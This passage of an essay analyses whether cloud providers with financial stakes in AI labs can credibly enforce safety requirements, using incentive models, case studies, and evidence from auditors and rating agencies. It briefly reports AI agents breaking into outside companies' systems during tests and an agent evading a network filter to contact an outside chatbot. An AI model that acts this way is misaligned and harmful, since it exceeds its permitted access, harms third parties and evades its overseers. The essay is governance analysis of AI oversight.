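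A group suspension would also be hard to sustain. A provider with no shares in OpenAI and no liability for accidents would gain new rent by taking on OpenAI's work and lose nothing if the model later caused harm. The other providers would expect at least one to do this, and so might decide not to suspend service.

Providers could agree that none of them would serve a lab that another had suspended for safety reasons. But under antitrust law, US courts are suspicious of agreements among competitors to refuse a customer, known as group boycotts, and might not accept safety as an excuse. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has already told investors that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more. In a footnote to their proposal, Heim and colleagues say they expect extra regulation to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would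 cover only very large providers and customers, but they leave the detailed analysis to others. Their argument is about government rules, so it leaves open whether providers could lawfully organise a suspension themselves.

A legal duty that applied to every provider would avoid most of this difficulty. Each provider would be obeying the law, not an agreement with its competitors. A lab would have nowhere to move its work, provided the duty also covered foreign providers and labs' own data centres. Zittrain writes that copyright owners' 2005 court victory over the file-sharing company Grokster had no practical effect on how people used such software. By then, the newest file-sharing systems had no central service that a court could shut down.

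### Enforcing too readily

Some providers might suspend a lab when they shouldn't. If Google suspended Anthropic and this removed 5% of Anthropic's value, or about $59 billion, Google would lose about $8 billion on its shares. But part of Anthropic's loss would come from customers leaving, and some of them would switch to Google's Gemini models. If a quarter of the lost value moved to Gemini, Google would gain nearly $15 billion. That would exceed its loss on the shares plus a month or two of Anthropic's cloud payments, whether or not Anthropic had done anything dangerous.

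Ignoring lost rent, a provider profits from suspending a competitor if the fraction of the competitor's lost value that it captures exceeds its stake in that competitor. For Google, that fraction is only about 13%. A larger stake would make Google less likely to abuse its power.

Google would still have good reasons to be careful, because a wrongful suspension might release Anthropic from its contract, and other customers would wonder whether Google might suspend them too. But if a law required Google to suspend unsafe labs and protected it from lawsuits for doing so, the legal risk would mostly disappear. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of private firms as public enforcers, warns that badly designed rules of this kind can give a company a lot of unaccountable authority. A provider that competes with a lab should have to show its evidence to someone independent, ideally before a long suspension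 begins.

Too much liability could also make a provider overcautious, even without rivalry. In the $1 trillion example, Microsoft would suspend OpenAI to reduce the risk by as little as 1.2 percentage points. But Microsoft would bear only 27% of the suspension's damage to OpenAI. If we count all of OpenAI's losses in both the costs and the benefits of suspension, it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 3 percentage points, or more if we include the disruption to OpenAI's customers. Zittrain cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, who thought strict liability would make online gatekeepers block too much.

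### Stakes in several labs

Verdict reports that Amazon's $50 billion deal with OpenAI started with a $15 billion investment, which is a little under 2% of OpenAI at the March valuation. Amazon's interest in Anthropic is far larger, at about $309 billion including its convertible notes.

This gives Amazon a good reason to worry about an accident at OpenAI. If the accident halved OpenAI's value, Amazon would lose $7.5 billion on its OpenAI shares. If it also frightened investors and Anthropic's value fell by 10%, Amazon would lose another $31 billion. If suspending OpenAI would cost Amazon $2 billion in business, the suspension would have to cut the risk of an accident by about 37 percentage points to pay off for Amazon's OpenAI shares alone. With the Anthropic loss included, a cut of about 7 points would be enough.

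The same holdings also give Amazon a reason to enforce unfairly, by being strict with OpenAI and lenient with Anthropic. If Amazon suspended OpenAI, and this took $42.6 billion off OpenAI's value and moved half of that to Anthropic, Amazon would gain about $5 billion, more than the suspension would cost it. If Amazon suspended Anthropic instead, its small stake in OpenAI would recover very little.

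Microsoft probably has the opposite incentives. It recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the quarter to June 2026 (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Reports Strong Q4 as Azure Crosses $100 Billion, Revenue Rises 18%*, 2026), but its stake in OpenAI is worth much more.

### Milder sanctions

A full suspension is the least credible threat because it is the most expensive to carry out. Heim and colleagues suggest slowing a suspicious job, turning it off, reducing the customer's computing power or charging a fine. They compare the temporary limits to a bank flagging a transaction while it investigates.

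The table shows how much cheaper the milder sanctions might be for Microsoft. The effects on OpenAI's value and Microsoft's business are assumptions, and the other inputs are unchanged.

| Sanction | Fraction of OpenAI's value removed (d) | Business lost (M) | Cost to Microsoft | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 0.1% | $0 | $0.2 billion | 0.2% |
| One-month delay to a new model | 0.5% | $0.2 billion | $1.4 billion | 1.2% |
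| A quarter less computing power for a month | 1.5% | $0.5 billion | $4.0 billion | 3.4% |
| One-month suspension of the whole account | 5% | $2 billion | $13.5 billion | 12% |
| Ending the contract | 20% | $24 billion | $70 billion | 61% |

A lab should find the threat of a delay much easier to believe than the threat of a suspension. But milder sanctions usually prevent less harm. Suppose a delay would cut the risk of an accident by 4 percentage points and a suspension would cut it by 10. The delay would cost Microsoft $1.4 billion and save it an expected $4.6 billion on its shares, while the suspension would cost $13.5 billion and save an expected $11.5 billion. Microsoft would choose the delay. If the accident would also do $1 trillion of damage to the public, the suspension would prevent $60 billion more of that expected harm than the delay would, but Microsoft would have no financial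 reason to take this into account.

Starting with a mild sanction can make a harsher one more credible, because the provider learns from the lab's response. If OpenAI answered a warning by running the missing test, the matter would be over. If OpenAI ignored the warning and then tried to get around a delay, Microsoft would have good reason to think the danger was greater than it had assumed. Its estimate of how much a suspension would cut the risk might rise from 5 percentage points to 15, which is above the threshold.

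This gradual approach takes time. A provider can use it when a lab is late with a safety report or is planning a risky training run, but a model that is already attacking other companies' computers could do most of its damage before the provider had finished sending warnings. For such emergencies, the contract would need to let the provider suspend service immediately and settle any dispute afterward.

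## What the providers have done when a lab's conduct was in question

If the model in the last section is roughly right, we would expect a provider to rarely suspend a lab on its own, and to be more willing to use measures that cost it little money, such as a private warning or a report to the government. Since 2022, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have faced several cases in which somebody objected to a lab's conduct. These cases are an imperfect test of the model, because in some of them nobody had accused the lab of breaking a safety requirement.

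### The removal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business and was supposed to put its mission ahead of investors' profits. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had accused Altman, in a report for the other directors, of lying repeatedly and creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. The directors relied partly on the report when they voted 4–0 to fire him, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Another director, Tasha McCauley, later testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

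Much of the evidence about Microsoft's response comes from the trial of Musk v. OpenAI in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission and accused Microsoft of helping. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning of Altman's firing and couldn't get clear reasons from OpenAI's directors. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he reassured customers their service would continue. He also tried to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, partly to stop them from joining Google or Musk's company xAI.

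Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would leave for Microsoft. Five days after the firing, the board reinstated Altman. Sutskever voted to reinstate him too, because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI.

Microsoft could have stayed neutral, promised to keep supplying computing power whoever ran OpenAI, or asked for an independent investigation before taking a side. Its job offer was a serious threat to the board because Microsoft owned the computers and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of the same work there. Microsoft probably helped to defeat a check that OpenAI already had, rather than acting as the extra check that Heim and colleagues hope for.

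Nadella acknowledged in court that a mass resignation would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft", according to The American Bazaar. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment, though Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero.

However, a company with no shares in OpenAI might have done the same if its products ran on OpenAI's models, as Microsoft's did. The directors had also given Nadella no specific safety violation to act on. And Altman might have returned without Microsoft's help, because so many employees were ready to leave.

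The choice of new directors is better evidence of what Microsoft wanted. Nadella's known objections were to Diane Greene, who used to run Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI later appointed her. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

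Microsoft had other ways to raise a safety concern. According to Piedmont Exedra, over its three investments it obtained the rights to take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology and to place 20 full-time Microsoft employees inside OpenAI. Those employees could in principle learn about a skipped test long before anyone outside the lab.

The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Nadella was testifying for a company Musk was suing, so he had good reason to present its conduct as ordinary business. His statements about protecting Microsoft's investment are more believable because they didn't obviously help his side.

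### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says teams from the companies prepared detailed records for the board, covering the risks they had found and how they had managed them. The provider and the lab thus agreed on a safety requirement and shared the job of enforcing it.

Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times an allegation that Microsoft had ignored this process. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then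 did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

Microsoft first denied this through its spokesman, Frank Shaw, who said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. After the Times published the article, Shaw said Microsoft had looked again and found a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article still contains only the original denial.

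Here the provider, Microsoft, had itself skipped the safety check, though it could have accepted a delay and waited for the review. OpenAI seems to have been the more cautious partner at one point. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about putting OpenAI's early model into Bing, because the model might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. Microsoft released the chatbot anyway.

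Microsoft's desire to improve its own product and take search users from Google explains this better than its shares in OpenAI do. Carelessness is also plausible. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, so the Bing team may have thought of the new model as a routine change to an existing trial. Shaw's first denial suggests that Microsoft's head office didn't know what the team had done, unless he was deliberately misleading the Times.

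A provider that builds a lab's models into its own products can't judge neutrally whether those models are ready. OpenAI's members of the safety board also deserve criticism if Kokotajlo is right that the board let the wider release go ahead.

Campbell described the Indian test again at the 2026 trial, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls the test one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. If so, the directors who lost to Altman and Microsoft in November 2023 were worried partly about something Microsoft did.

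### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. They couldn't agree, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the US government had never publicly given to an American company.

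In this dispute, the Pentagon objected to restrictions that Anthropic itself had placed on military uses of Claude. Anthropic had not broken a safety requirement, so a provider that kept selling Claude was not excusing unsafe conduct.

The label bars the Pentagon from using Anthropic's models and requires defence contractors to certify that they don't use them in their work for the department, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft moves to back Anthropic in legal battle with Pentagon*. Cloud companies that sell to the Pentagon could have avoided any dispute by dropping Claude. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers studied the rule and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Amazon also kept offering Claude to its other customers, and Google very probably did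 too, since the cloud companies were still bringing in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

The label had more effect on projects that were clearly military. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reports that Anthropic had to stop working with Palantir, a contractor that used Claude in software for running military missions.

Microsoft went further and filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. The company asked a federal judge in San Francisco to block the label temporarily, arguing that immediate enforcement would harm Microsoft and other contractors that depend on Anthropic's technology, according to GeekWire. It also called the label an unprecedented response to a contract dispute. As an investor in Anthropic, Microsoft had a financial reason to help. But a contractor with no stake in Anthropic would also have disliked having to remove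 Claude from its products, or feared that the Pentagon would blacklist another supplier next.

The courts have disagreed about the label. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

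Microsoft's conduct suggests that a provider will obey a government order but read it as narrowly as the wording allows, at least when the order would deprive it of a valuable supplier. It might well treat an order to stop serving an unsafe lab the same way.

### Amazon's report about Fable 5

Amazon's conduct in June 2026 looks more like policing, because it told Anthropic about a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as a general-purpose version of Mythos, a model it had given only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak and that it gave users information they could use in a cyberattack.

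On 11 June Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also told the White House, and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models. Early that evening the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring government approval before Anthropic could make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. The US government had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier model before. Six days later the models were still offline, and the two sides were negotiating.

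Amazon could have told only Anthropic and waited for a fix. Going further put its investment at risk. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, so if Amazon's stake was about 15%, each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon roughly $1.4 billion. If shareholders always protected their investments, Amazon would have stayed silent.

But people disagree about why Amazon spoke up:

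- Jassy may have been alarmed. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's, according to Herrera and Nolan.
- Amazon may have wanted to hurt a rival. It owns part of OpenAI, develops its own models and sells competing ones through Bedrock. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst quoted by Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, thought that Amazon was losing the race to build the best model and wouldn't suffer much if the leader stumbled.
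- Amazon may have been looking after its relationship with the government, which is a large cloud customer. A company that knew about a security flaw and kept quiet could be in serious trouble if somebody later used it.

Jassy may also not have expected such a drastic result. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he raised the flaw during a call already scheduled about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share its report. Axios also found that at least five other companies had called the administration about Fable. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the release, so officials might have acted without Amazon.

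In Kraakman's terms, Amazon acted as a whistleblower and left the punishment to the government. The government's order applied whichever cloud Anthropic used, so Amazon avoided the difficulty of enforcing alone. Amazon also didn't have to suspend service to Anthropic and risk a claim for breach of contract.

It isn't clear that Amazon was right about the danger. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same information. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people would ask to defend their own software. Dozens of security executives signed a letter making a similar argument. But a person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the flaw or paused access.

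Amazon's report is the best example of a part-owner reporting a lab, but it may also be an example of overreaction. No independent expert had publicly tested Amazon's claims when the report reached people with the power to withdraw the model. A provider that competes with a lab can do it a lot of damage with such a report, at little legal risk to itself.

### The agent incidents of July to September 2026

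In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

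Both labs then stopped some of their work:

- OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got round a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. It covered training, testing and some uses of its most capable models.

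OpenAI and Anthropic announced these pauses as their own decisions. Their providers could have privately asked for the pauses or for stricter conditions before training resumed, and could also have withheld some of the machines meant for new training runs. Under standard cloud terms, an attack on another company's systems would probably give a provider better grounds for suspending service than a missed safety test. But once a lab has itself paused the dangerous work, a suspension would cause losses and prevent little further harm. So we can't infer from the pauses what Microsoft would have done if OpenAI had carried on.

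OpenAI's valuation rose by nearly half between March and November 2026, although the company paused work twice in between. This offers a clue about one of the most uncertain numbers in the model, the fraction of a lab's value that a sanction would remove. Investors might have paid even more if OpenAI had never paused, and OpenAI chose what to stop and when. Still, a few weeks without some training evidently didn't ruin the company. This suggests that a provider could more easily afford to threaten to delay a training run, but we can infer little from it about a suspension that took ChatGPT offline.

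A lab might not pause next time if its competitors kept going. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. Pressure from a provider would matter most in that situation, but the summer's pauses give us no example of it.

### Parler and an Israeli military unit

Cloud companies have cut off other customers in which they held no comparable stake. Amazon, for example, suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, on 10 January 2021, four days after rioters attacked the US Capitol. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of violent posts over several weeks. It gave Parler about a day's notice of the suspension and said that Parler wasn't removing such posts effectively. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler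 stayed offline for about a month while it found another host.

Amazon could have given Parler more time to improve its moderation. But Apple and Google had already removed Parler's app from their stores, and many people would have blamed Amazon for continuing to host Parler. Parler was also far too small to affect Amazon's profits.

Microsoft took a more limited step in September 2025, when it disabled some of the storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It hired outside lawyers to investigate and found evidence that supported parts of the report before disabling the services. It left other services to the Israeli military running.

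Microsoft could have done nothing, or ended more of its military contracts, as some of its employees were demanding. The employees' protests and the press coverage probably pushed it to act. The case also illustrates two weaknesses of cloud enforcement. Microsoft said it didn't examine the customer's own data, so it had to rely on its business records and journalists' findings. The Guardian also later reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, well before Microsoft disabled anything.

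These two suspensions don't fit the model perfectly. A provider that held no shares in the customer, faced no legal liability and cared only about direct costs would have had no reason to act. Amazon and Microsoft apparently cared about what their other customers, their employees and the public would think. Concern for reputation can therefore act as a penalty for doing nothing. It had to outweigh only a small loss of revenue in Parler's case, but would have to outweigh billions of dollars in OpenAI's. However, an accident at a frontier lab would also cause much greater public anger.

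The comparison is too weak to show that providers punish customers they have no stake in and protect those they have invested in. Parler and Unit 8200 differed from OpenAI and Anthropic in size as well as ownership, and far fewer businesses would notice if Parler or Unit 8200 went offline. Outsiders could read Parler's posts, whereas it takes specialists to judge whether a lab has tested a model properly. The offences were different too. To isolate the effect of money, we would need something like two labs that committed the same breach, with the same provider holding a large stake in only one.

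### What stays private

There are only a handful of cases, and most became public because of a lawsuit, a former employee or a leak. Nadella objected to Greene and Gordon in private messages in 2023. The court had redacted their names, which came out only when Musk's lawyers questioned Nadella in 2026. Microsoft confirmed the Indian test more than a year after it happened, and only because Kokotajlo had spoken to a reporter. The account of Amazon's calls in June 2026 relies heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom had an interest in blaming Amazon or Anthropic.

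If providers press labs in private, the public record could make them look worse than they are. If a Microsoft employee at OpenAI noticed a missing test and persuaded the lab to run it, neither company would have much reason to announce it. Reporters would be more likely to hear about a quarrel. But a provider that noticed the missing test and agreed to ignore it would have an even stronger reason to keep quiet.

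## Evidence from auditors, rating agencies and pollution inspectors

Too little is publicly known about cloud providers to tell how strongly money affects their decisions. But companies have long paid the auditors and rating agencies that judge them, and economists have measured how this affects those judgements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator since 1996. Plants in the study normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't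 taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half the plants to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
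- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to their accuracy. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some plants still under the old rules. About 56% of the true readings were within legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 84%. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the real figure was 59%. They favoured numbers just under the limit, which would attract little attention.

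The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell: about six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. The drop was clear only for water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

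Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the plant's utilities cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better information seems to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change separately. The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. Over a longer period, auditors might have started colluding with the people who rechecked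 their work.

Gujarat acted on the results. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that in 2015 the regulator introduced random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL adds that software now picks the auditor, so regulators have no say in the choice.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to study the effect of the change by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

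When only Moody's charged issuers for ratings, it rated bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Improvements in companies' finances probably don't explain the rise, because they should have affected both agencies' ratings. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more need of a good rating.

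Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, according to Jiang and colleagues' summary of their study (2011), equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The rise cut issuers' interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, saving them $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

The study covers only one agency's switch, about fifty years ago, and a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. An issuer that pays an agency may also give it more confidential information. Some evidence suggests that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change. Cloud providers' partnerships with labs involve the same trade-off between independence and access to information.

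Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so they benefit when a risky bond gets a good rating. This is an unpublished draft about a single agency, but it suggests that having someone other than the labs pay for safety checks could also introduce bias.

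### Customers who bring more business

Rating agencies also seem to favour their bigger customers. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans. Issuers divide each deal into slices (tranches) with different levels of risk, which agencies rate separately. A few large issuers used the same three agencies repeatedly, so an agency that upset one large issuer could lose a lot of business. This is closer to the relationship between hyperscalers and labs than the Gujarat audit market was.

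Efing and Hau measured how much of each issuer's debt each agency rated in the 12 months around a deal, then tested whether issuers got better ratings from the agencies they used more. Their main sample contains 1,404 deal-agency pairs from 672 mostly European deals between 1999 and 2011. They controlled for the proportion of loans with overdue payments, and for guarantees and other protections against losses.

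To compare whole deals, they converted the ratings into the extra interest that investors normally demand for debt with those ratings. The average was 0.10 percentage points. An issuer that gave an agency one standard deviation more business got ratings that implied about 41% less extra interest, or 0.04 percentage points. That would be worth $400,000 a year on a $1 billion deal. (The 41% comes from a logarithmic model, and an exact conversion gives about 34%.)

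The effect was stronger for complex deals with many tranches. It was also nearly three times as strong in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 as before the boom or after the financial crisis. Efing and Hau suggest that favours are harder to detect in complex deals and less likely to damage an agency's reputation when few borrowers are defaulting.

Commercial staff could influence how ratings were made. In a lawsuit against S&P, the US Justice Department cited a 2004 memo that gave client relationship managers a role in discussing the rating criteria.

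However, Efing and Hau couldn't randomly assign business to agencies. An issuer may have chosen the agency that already rated its deals most generously. In that case, the study would overstate how much agencies favour existing customers, though agencies would still have learned that leniency attracts business. Efing and Hau also compared customers only with one another, so they couldn't detect leniency that benefited all of them equally.

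Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Structured debt was Moody's largest source of revenue between 2000 and 2008, and it defaulted unusually often for its ratings. But the housing crash would have caused many of those defaults even if Moody's had been honest, and honest ratings could still have been too high if its models were wrong.

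### Moody's and its shareholders' companies

Shared ownership can create a conflict of interest even when the customer pays no more than others. Moody's became a listed company in 2000, and from 2001 to 2010 Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it. Both investors also owned shares in many of the companies that Moody's rated.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, compared Moody's ratings with those S&P and Fitch gave the same bonds. Moody's was more favourable when the issuer was an important investment of Berkshire or Davis, both Moody's shareholders. An earlier version, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), found that the favour increased with the size of the investment and how long the shareholder had held it. Issuer characteristics didn't explain the pattern, and there was no sign that Moody's simply knew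 more about these companies.

Moody's also took an average of 71 days longer than S&P to downgrade bonds linked to its two large shareholders, the Financial Times reported, describing an early draft. The draft covered an average of 62 companies in which those shareholders had stakes of at least 0.25%, according to InsuranceNewsNet.

Going public may have made Moody's more lenient in general. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that its ratings of corporate bonds and structured debt became more favourable than S&P's after the listing. But general leniency wouldn't explain why Moody's particularly favoured its shareholders' investments. A recent preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimates what ratings Berkshire's companies would have received if Moody's had not listed, and also finds that their actual ratings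 were persistently higher.

None of this proves that anyone at Berkshire or Davis asked for a favour. Rajgopal told Emory Business that the study didn't show deliberate manipulation, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke." An analyst might go easy on companies a major shareholder has invested in without being told to. Berkshire and Davis may also have chosen companies with strengths that the researchers couldn't measure.

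Small shared holdings are too common to be very informative. Yixiao Jiang reports in slides from 2019, *Semiparametric Estimation of a Credit Rating Model*, that companies partly owned by Moody's shareholders issued 90% of the bonds Moody's rated between 2001 and 2016. The size of the holding is more informative, because Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's favoured companies more when the shareholders had more at stake.

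Amazon and Google have a more direct interest in Anthropic than Moody's had in Berkshire's companies. If a generous rating helped one of those companies borrow cheaply, the gain went to Berkshire, not Moody's. Amazon and Google own their Anthropic shares directly, so they would keep any gain from ignoring a breach but also lose money in a disaster. The Moody's studies are therefore more relevant to breaches that a provider thinks are probably harmless, such as a late safety report, than to ones that could destroy the lab.

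### Auditors who stood up to large clients

Studies of company auditors are more encouraging. An auditor checks a company's accounts and must warn investors if it seriously doubts that the company will survive the next year. This warning, called a going-concern opinion, can frighten lenders and customers, so a company in trouble has a strong reason to press its auditor not to issue one.

Reynolds and Francis (2001), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether the five largest accounting firms in the US went easier on large clients. They measured each client's size relative to the local office that audited it, because a client that hardly matters to a national firm can provide much of one office's income. They looked at going-concern opinions and at accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can use to inflate profits. They found no sign of favouritism and, if anything, the auditors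 were stricter with larger clients.

The main weakness is that Reynolds and Francis had to estimate each client's importance from its sales, which may not closely match what it paid in audit fees. American companies didn't yet have to publish those fees. Larger companies may also keep better accounts, although the researchers tried to control for such differences.

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) used data on actual fees to study more than a thousand financially distressed American companies. They found no significant link between the chance of a going-concern opinion and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. Critics had worried that accounting firms were earning so much from consulting and other services that they would be afraid to upset a client over its audit.

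This study is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that fees had no effect. Only a small minority of the companies received a first going-concern opinion, so the researchers could have missed a modest bias. An auditor might also refuse to hide a likely bankruptcy but still let a client exaggerate its profits.

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, offers a reason auditors might resist pressure from their clients. An auditor spends time learning a new client's business, and the client faces costs if it switches auditors, so keeping an existing client is valuable. This tempts the auditor to overlook a violation. But if people find out, the auditor may lose other clients too, because they are paying for an opinion that investors trust.

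Suppose each client is worth $1 million to an audit firm. If the firm hides a client's violation, there is a 10% chance that someone will discover it, in which case 5% of the firm's other clients will leave. A firm with 1,000 clients would expect to lose about $5 million by hiding the violation, but at most $1 million by reporting it. A firm with 20 clients would expect to lose only about $95,000 by hiding it, so it has a financial reason to stay quiet.

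A large firm still has an incentive to hide a client's violation if that client is valuable enough. If one client were worth $10 million to the firm with 1,000 clients, hiding that client's violation would be profitable again.

Lawsuits could make an auditor stricter with a large client. When a big company collapses, more investors lose money and can sue the auditor. If hiding a violation at such a company added $20 million to the auditor's expected damages, the auditor would lose money by hiding it, even to keep a client worth $10 million to the firm. This could explain why Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were, if anything, stricter with large clients.

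Concern for reputation doesn't always keep auditors and rating agencies honest. Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron, which shows that the punishment can be severe but that fear of it doesn't always prevent bad audits. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, yet false reporting was still widespread. Efing and Hau suggest that reputation matters less when investors are too trusting, or when regulations give them a reason to prefer inflated ratings.

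### How similar cloud providers are

The table compares these gatekeepers with a cloud provider that enforces safety requirements.
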